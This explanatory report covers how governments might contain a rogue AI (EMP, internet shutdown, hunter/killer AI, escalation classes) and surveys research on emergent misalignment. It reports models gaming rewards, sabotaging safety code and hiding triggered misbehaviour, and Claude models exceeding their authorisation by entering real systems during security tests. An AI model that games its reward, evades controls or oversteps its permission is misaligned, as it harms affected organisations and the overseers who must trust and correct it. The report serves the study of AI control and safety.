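The first option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground, where each would emit an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Each pulse would be close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions.

Nobody knows how much equipment this would destroy. A building with metal siding and no windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and the buildings that house large computing facilities may protect equipment well. The pulses could also wreck power grids that people need more than the AI does, especially if the AI has shielded robots or backups. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate.

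#### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer described three ways to stop a rogue AI from spreading and coordinating over the internet. The first is to withdraw the messages that networks exchange about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest providers did this at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those providers are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.

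The second is to shut down the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States, so this may be easier. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. A rogue AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

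The third is to disconnect the buildings where networks exchange traffic and the places where undersea cables come ashore. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But there are more than a thousand exchanges and about 600 cables, as well as satellites and private links, so some traffic would still get through.

Any of these shutdowns would badly disrupt ordinary life and would at best contain the rogue AI. People would still have to remove it and coordinate that work without the internet.

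A nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown doesn't require a defender that copies itself or steals computing power, but either would do some of the damage that people fear from a rogue AI.

#### Specialised AI

Vermeer's third option is to send AI after the rogue AI, and he described two kinds. One is digital vermin, which Gruetzemacher also discusses. They would spread and compete for computing power, and they would also have to break into machines and modify themselves to survive in new places, which means copying most of the rogue AI's methods.

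The other is a hunter/killer AI, which would also break into infected machines and spread between them, but to delete the rogue AI. Its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scrounge computing power from many scattered devices.

Vermeer doubted that a hunter/killer AI could be both effective and under human control, since it might need as much independence as its opponent. But he thought its extra computing power might make up for the restraints. Gruetzemacher is more pessimistic and expects that a hunter would need to be about as unconstrained as its opponent. Nobody has built such a hunter, so neither view has been tested.

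Digital vermin seem more likely than a hunter/killer AI to take on a rogue AI's drives. Vermeer classed both as tools, narrow systems with little or no agency, but vermin that modify themselves and compete to survive may not stay that way. The versions best at avoiding removal would leave the most copies, and they might avoid removal by their makers too. Vermeer thought a built-in off switch would be ideal but possibly optional, partly because the rogue AI might find it and use it against the vermin. A hunter would face less of this selection pressure if its operators ran it from their own data centres and chose each new version.

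An AI hunter may not have to spread. It could run in a data centre and search network traffic and payment records, then tell the owners of infected machines what to delete or, with a warrant, send a deletion command, as police have done with botnets. This would work only where defenders could get the records and reach the machines.

Vermeer found none of the three options reliable, though he thought specialised AI more likely to work than the other two. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, because he was looking for methods with global reach. His pessimism therefore applies to a rogue AI that has already spread everywhere. He concluded that governments should concentrate on prevention and plan with other countries before a crisis.

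### What participants chose in RAND's exercise

RAND has also asked people what they would do, in a two-hour exercise it ran four times beginning in spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The 50 participants played senior national security advisers to the US president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

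The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible, and participants' choices depended heavily on the answer. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had done it, but to work closely with China to stop the spread if a rogue AI had, and they couldn't do both.

Participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame. They chose to harden critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Hardening has the practical advantage that it doesn't require identifying the attacker first, as hunting does.

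A week later in the story, participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. All four groups wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who co-wrote the exercise report, examined those weapons in his paper the following month. Every group also wanted to shut down selected systems and set up a private channel to China, and at least some people in each group wanted to use AI for cyber defence.

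The participants' choices don't show that these measures would work. They doubted the government could carry out even a selective shutdown, because it would need help from the many companies that make and run the systems. Many participants also thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario.

Participants said that the country needed a detailed response plan before any such crisis. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

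### Containing first and hunting later

Gruetzemacher's incident-response framework of May 2026 separates accidents from cases where an AI actively resists. For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to each other too fast for people to follow, he proposed automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash. Operators could reset them quickly once they had fixed the problem. For an AI that resists, he proposed that people escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

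He divided the measures against a resisting AI into three classes:

- **Class 0** covers closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and sending in countermeasure AI. The disruption goes no further than a single data centre.
- **Class 1** covers cutting networks, shutting down groups of data centres and coordinating with other countries.
- **Class 2** covers shutting down power and production, which could endanger billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care.

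Governments should move up a class only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause. It isn't entirely clear which class a hunter/killer AI belongs in, because countermeasure AI is in the mildest class but a footnote puts Vermeer's specialised AI in Class 1.

Vermeer proposed specialised AI as a way to contain a rogue AI, but Gruetzemacher thought it would be more useful after containment, because it can't immediately cut off the data centres, networks and power that a rogue AI needs. People who control that infrastructure would stop the spread, and the specialised AI could then hunt for the remaining copies.

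The removal arithmetic supports this order. Removing 29 percent of the remaining copies each month only holds the number steady while the AI keeps making new ones, but if containment stopped all new copies, the same rate would eliminate 99 percent of them in a little over 13 months. That is a long time to go without normal networks, and the government would face growing pressure to use a faster and less restrained hunter. Stores of food and backup power would ease that pressure.

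Governments can also prepare by building limits that an AI can't overcome through intelligence alone. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, pointed out that even a superintelligence would be bound by the laws of physics and the limits of computation. Gruetzemacher gave the example of robots that stop working unless equipment under human control regularly authorises them. He also suggested that power stations keep physical off switches that no cyberattack alone can bypass. A rogue AI would have to persuade a person to help it get past such a switch.

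## Can defenders match a rogue AI's skills without taking on its conduct?

A defender has to know how attackers work, whether it hunts rogue AI or only repairs the flaws that rogue AI exploits. Developers can train a model to know this, but the training can change more than they intend. Experiments since 2025 suggest that a model can pick up broad bad behaviour from one narrow bad habit, and that the apparent reason for the habit strongly affects whether the behaviour spreads.

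### The insecure-code experiment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained the finished model further, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each, a user asked for ordinary help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The trained model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026) by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears in a model after training on one narrow kind.

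The model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6 percent on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to the model's general behaviour, though even 6 percent would be alarming in a defender with administrator access to a hospital network.

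Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same flawed code as before, but with the user asking for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither set produced broad misalignment. The researchers suggested that bad intentions are needed to explain why a model would slip flaws into a trusting user's program, but not why it would supply flawed code on request.

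This is encouraging for defenders. A model that learns to break into a computer because its owner wants a security test is closer to the teaching example than to the original one. It can learn the skill without learning to betray the people it works for.

### How dependable is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so consistently. Both had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models were generally more susceptible, which is a difficulty for defenders because they would want large models for difficult work.

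The timing was more helpful, because models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so developers could stop training in between. Across the cases where misalignment appeared, stopping early kept an average of 93 percent of the coding skill. If losing 7 percent of a skill made a defender 7 percent less effective, then under the contest formula it would need about 8 percent more resources to compensate, which a defender with a large lead could easily supply.

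Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the popular explanation that the effect occurs because the model adopts an evil persona. They measured how close various prompts were to the training data in the original model's internal activity. Closer prompts tended to draw worse answers after training, with an average correlation between distance and misalignment of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting the data in another format, such as turning bad medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

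If they are right, a defender trained on attacks would be most likely to misbehave during security work, when it also has the most access. An operator who tested it only on general questions could miss the problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that two models can misbehave at similar overall rates but in quite different ways, so a single score can also mislead. An operator needs to know separately whether a defender lies, resists shutdown or gathers access it doesn't need.

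Corrective training does not reliably fix a misaligned model either. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to fix the model, and it stayed well behaved even when they tried to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid improvement largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

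### When permission becomes a trigger

Later work also weakened the reassuring result about training on insecure code for legitimate teaching. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version of the insecure code. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when they added a note saying that the user was preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1 percent of its answers to the same questions were misaligned. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. The effect varies between models, as GPT-4o barely showed it, at 0.3 percent.

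Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar weakness. In GPT-4o models trained on a mixture with 20 percent insecure code, misalignment stayed below 0.4 percent on standard questions. It rose to 22.3 percent when the prompt told the model to format its answer as Python code, as in the training examples.

These results matter because a defender would see the cues from its training every day at work. For example, if every attack in its training data came with a statement that the work was authorised, so would every real assignment. Operators should therefore test a defender's honesty and obedience with the same wording, tools and file formats it will see in use.

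### Cheating with and without permission

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Models can learn to do this during reinforcement learning, where developers score a model's attempts and reinforce the behavior that scored well. In a coding task, for example, a program can exit before the tests run and still be counted as passing.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that models which learned to reward hack also began to misbehave in other situations, cooperating with malicious people and reasoning about harmful goals. In one test, a model tried to sabotage code for safety research 12 percent of the time. But telling models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced final misalignment by 75 to 90 percent,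 even though the models still hacked.

Defender AI could easily face this kind of training. If developers reward a defender for each rogue agent it reports, it could learn to plant fake ones. Telling it during training that such tricks are acceptable might keep the habit from spreading to the rest of its conduct, but it would still have learned to plant fake agents, so developers would also need to fix the reward.

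*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model had to cheat to pass. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but those given an inoculation prompt behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

They then tried giving the permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model accepted this view and defended it in debates. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Jose and Stastny think the documents, which were meant to break the link between cheating and bad conduct, may have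 strengthened it.

This suggests that developers shouldn't rely on teaching a defender, as a general rule, that attackers' methods are fine in a good cause. Permission tied to the task worked better, but that evidence is unsettled because another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts on the models it tested.

### Models that do security work

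Training on security data can make a model easier to attack. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) reports that such training improved models' security knowledge, with accuracy of up to 92.5 percent on one benchmark, but made them more likely to disclose sensitive information and more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. A rogue AI could exploit these weaknesses to take control of a model, even though the model hasn't acquired a rogue AI's drives.

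Other experiments used bad security advice. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which training on such advice produced more emergent misalignment than training on insecure code did. Bad advice teaches a model to fail people who trust it, so it is a poor substitute for training in authorised attacks. None of these experiments did what would be most useful to defenders, which is to train a model to attack systems with the owner's permission and then measure whether it becomes dishonest or power-seeking elsewhere.

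Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models, using attackers' methods in security tests, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. The models were also running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

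The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). At that rate, a million runs would include about 43 such runs. This is only a rough guide, since the model may have had no chance to reach a real system in many of the runs.

The false information about the simulation doesn't fully excuse the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. These incidents show that a model can exceed its permission by pursuing its assignment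 too hard, without any desire for power, but they don't show that practising attacks had changed the models.

### Can good conduct carry over too?

Bad habits can spread beyond their original setting, so developers have tried to make good ones spread too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, which cut misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in these examples also explained its ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3 percent.

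The researchers' most efficient method used training examples in which a person, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma. The person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a careful answer. This reduced misconduct to about 1 percent, and the model also did better on a broader safety assessment. Training on dilemmas like those in the test needed 28 times as much text to reduce misconduct to the same level. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more in unfamiliar situations than later models did.

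A defender might benefit from the same approach. Its developer could train it to explain to a police officer why a warrant for one server doesn't cover the server next to it, as well as showing it examples of officers stopping at the right server. But Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encouraged it. A defender that starts with good principles may lose them if its training rewards captures regardless of the methods it used.

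Other attempts have had mixed results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about their intended principles before the usual alignment training. Models with identical later training could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that, in realistic chats and agent tasks, models trained on documents about aligned AI behaved little differently from models trained on documents about misaligned AI.

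In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods carried over and others didn't. A developer therefore can't assume that a defender that behaves well in conversation will still do so during a long pursuit across unfamiliar networks. Lindsey added that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder for people to check why a model acted as it did.

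### Undercover police

Human institutions have long dealt with people who use criminals' methods for lawful ends. An undercover officer may have to buy drugs or handle stolen goods to keep a gang's trust. Governments try to stop this from becoming ordinary crime by limiting what the officer may do and requiring someone else to approve it.

In Britain, the Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021 lets certain public bodies authorise crimes by undercover officers and informants. The approving official must believe the conduct is necessary and proportionate, and must consider whether lawful means could achieve the same result. An independent judicial commissioner must receive notice within seven days, but the crime may already have happened by then. In the United States, Justice Department guidelines require written approval before an FBI informant commits a crime and limit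 each approval to 90 days.

These rules have often failed in practice. In 2005 the Justice Department's inspector general examined a sample of FBI informant files and found that 87 percent contained violations of the guidelines. Supervisors were sometimes at fault. John Connolly, an FBI agent in Boston, protected his informant, the gang leader James "Whitey" Bulger, and warned him about investigations. A jury convicted Connolly of racketeering in 2002.

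London's Special Demonstration Squad, which infiltrated political groups from 1968 to 2008, failed in another way. Its officers often spent years undercover. Some deceived women into long sexual relationships, and many used the identities of dead children. Few people knew enough about these methods to ask whether they were justified. The public inquiry into undercover policing concluded in 2023 that if senior officials had properly asked, they would have had to close the squad early on.

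Mark Kennedy, an officer in a different unit, spent about seven years among environmental activists. In 2011 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 20 of them because prosecutors hadn't disclosed his secret recordings to the defence.

The comparison supports limiting which methods defenders borrow, but it also shows that written rules accomplish little when supervisors ignore them or nobody outside the unit can see what happens. Officers' records are weaker evidence about whether breaking the law changes a person's character, because some officers may have been unsuitable from the start and a bad supervisor can misuse even a loyal agent. AI has one practical advantage in that an operator can delete a copy of a defender after an assignment and start again from the original.

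### Safeguards and their cost in speed

#### Authorisation for each use

An operator could require a person's approval each time a defender uses an attacker's method, such as entering a machine through a software flaw. The approval should name the target, the method and the purpose. This limits mistakes and gives investigators a record to check.

An AI defender shouldn't decide for itself whether an approval is real. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), researchers told four models that they were doing authorised penetration testing (breaking into a system at its owner's request). No model refused in 400 trials, and a rogue AI could make the same claim of permission. A safer design would make the attack tools work only with a digital key that a person issues for one target, so that a defender couldn't act on a false claim.

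Suppose a defender requests 300 approvals a day and each takes five minutes to review. Four people working ordinary shifts could handle the 25 hours of daily review, but each action would still wait five minutes. A rogue AI that needs 30 seconds to move to another machine could move ten times in that time. Approving a whole operation at once would be faster, as when one warrant covers a list of infected computers, but the approver would know less about each step.

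#### Separate systems for study and action

Developers could use one AI to study attacks and a separate one to act on real networks. The AI studying attacks would work in a sealed laboratory and produce a description of the attack, a software fix or a tested deletion command. The other AI would use that output without having trained on attacks itself. If the laboratory AI became misaligned, it would have no direct access to customers' machines.

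This works only if the laboratory is sealed, and the Claude incidents show that isn't guaranteed. Schreiber and Goldstein cite evidence that a model can pick up misalignment by training on another model's output, so people should check any findings the systems exchange and avoid using the laboratory model's raw output as training data. A less complete separation would put dangerous knowledge in parts of a single model that operators can switch off, an approach Anthropic studied in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026).

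Separating the study of a rogue AI from the system that acts against it slows the defenders whenever the rogue AI changes its methods. If it changes them every six hours, and the defenders need two hours to study the new method, test a response and hand it over, their acting system is up to date for only four hours in every six. If that process takes six hours, every response arrives too late. Separation therefore suits routine repairs better than fast pursuit.

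#### Time limits

Operators can make a defender's access expire after a few hours and delete the working copy at the end of an assignment. This addresses a risk of long undercover postings, in which unusual powers gradually become normal. Deleting the copy also removes whatever it picked up from its recent work, which matters because a model's behaviour can change without further training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Afonin and colleagues in which examples of bad medical or security advice in the prompt alone produced misaligned answers 2 to 17 percent of the time.

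If access lasts eight hours and renewal takes 20 minutes, the defender spends 4 percent of its time waiting. Lost knowledge is a bigger problem, because a new copy has to learn where the rogue AI has been and what it has tried. The operator can pass on notes, but someone should check them first, since they could also pass on bad habits. A rogue AI that knew the schedule could also wait for the changeover to act.

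Starting again from the original model doesn't help if the operator chose the wrong one. The experiments on insecure code and reward hacking track changes inside a model during training. They don't cover selection among many models. When operators copy the most successful defenders, they also copy any hoarding that helped those defenders win, even though no model has learned anything new. To prevent this, operators have to check how a defender won before they copy it, which delays every upgrade.
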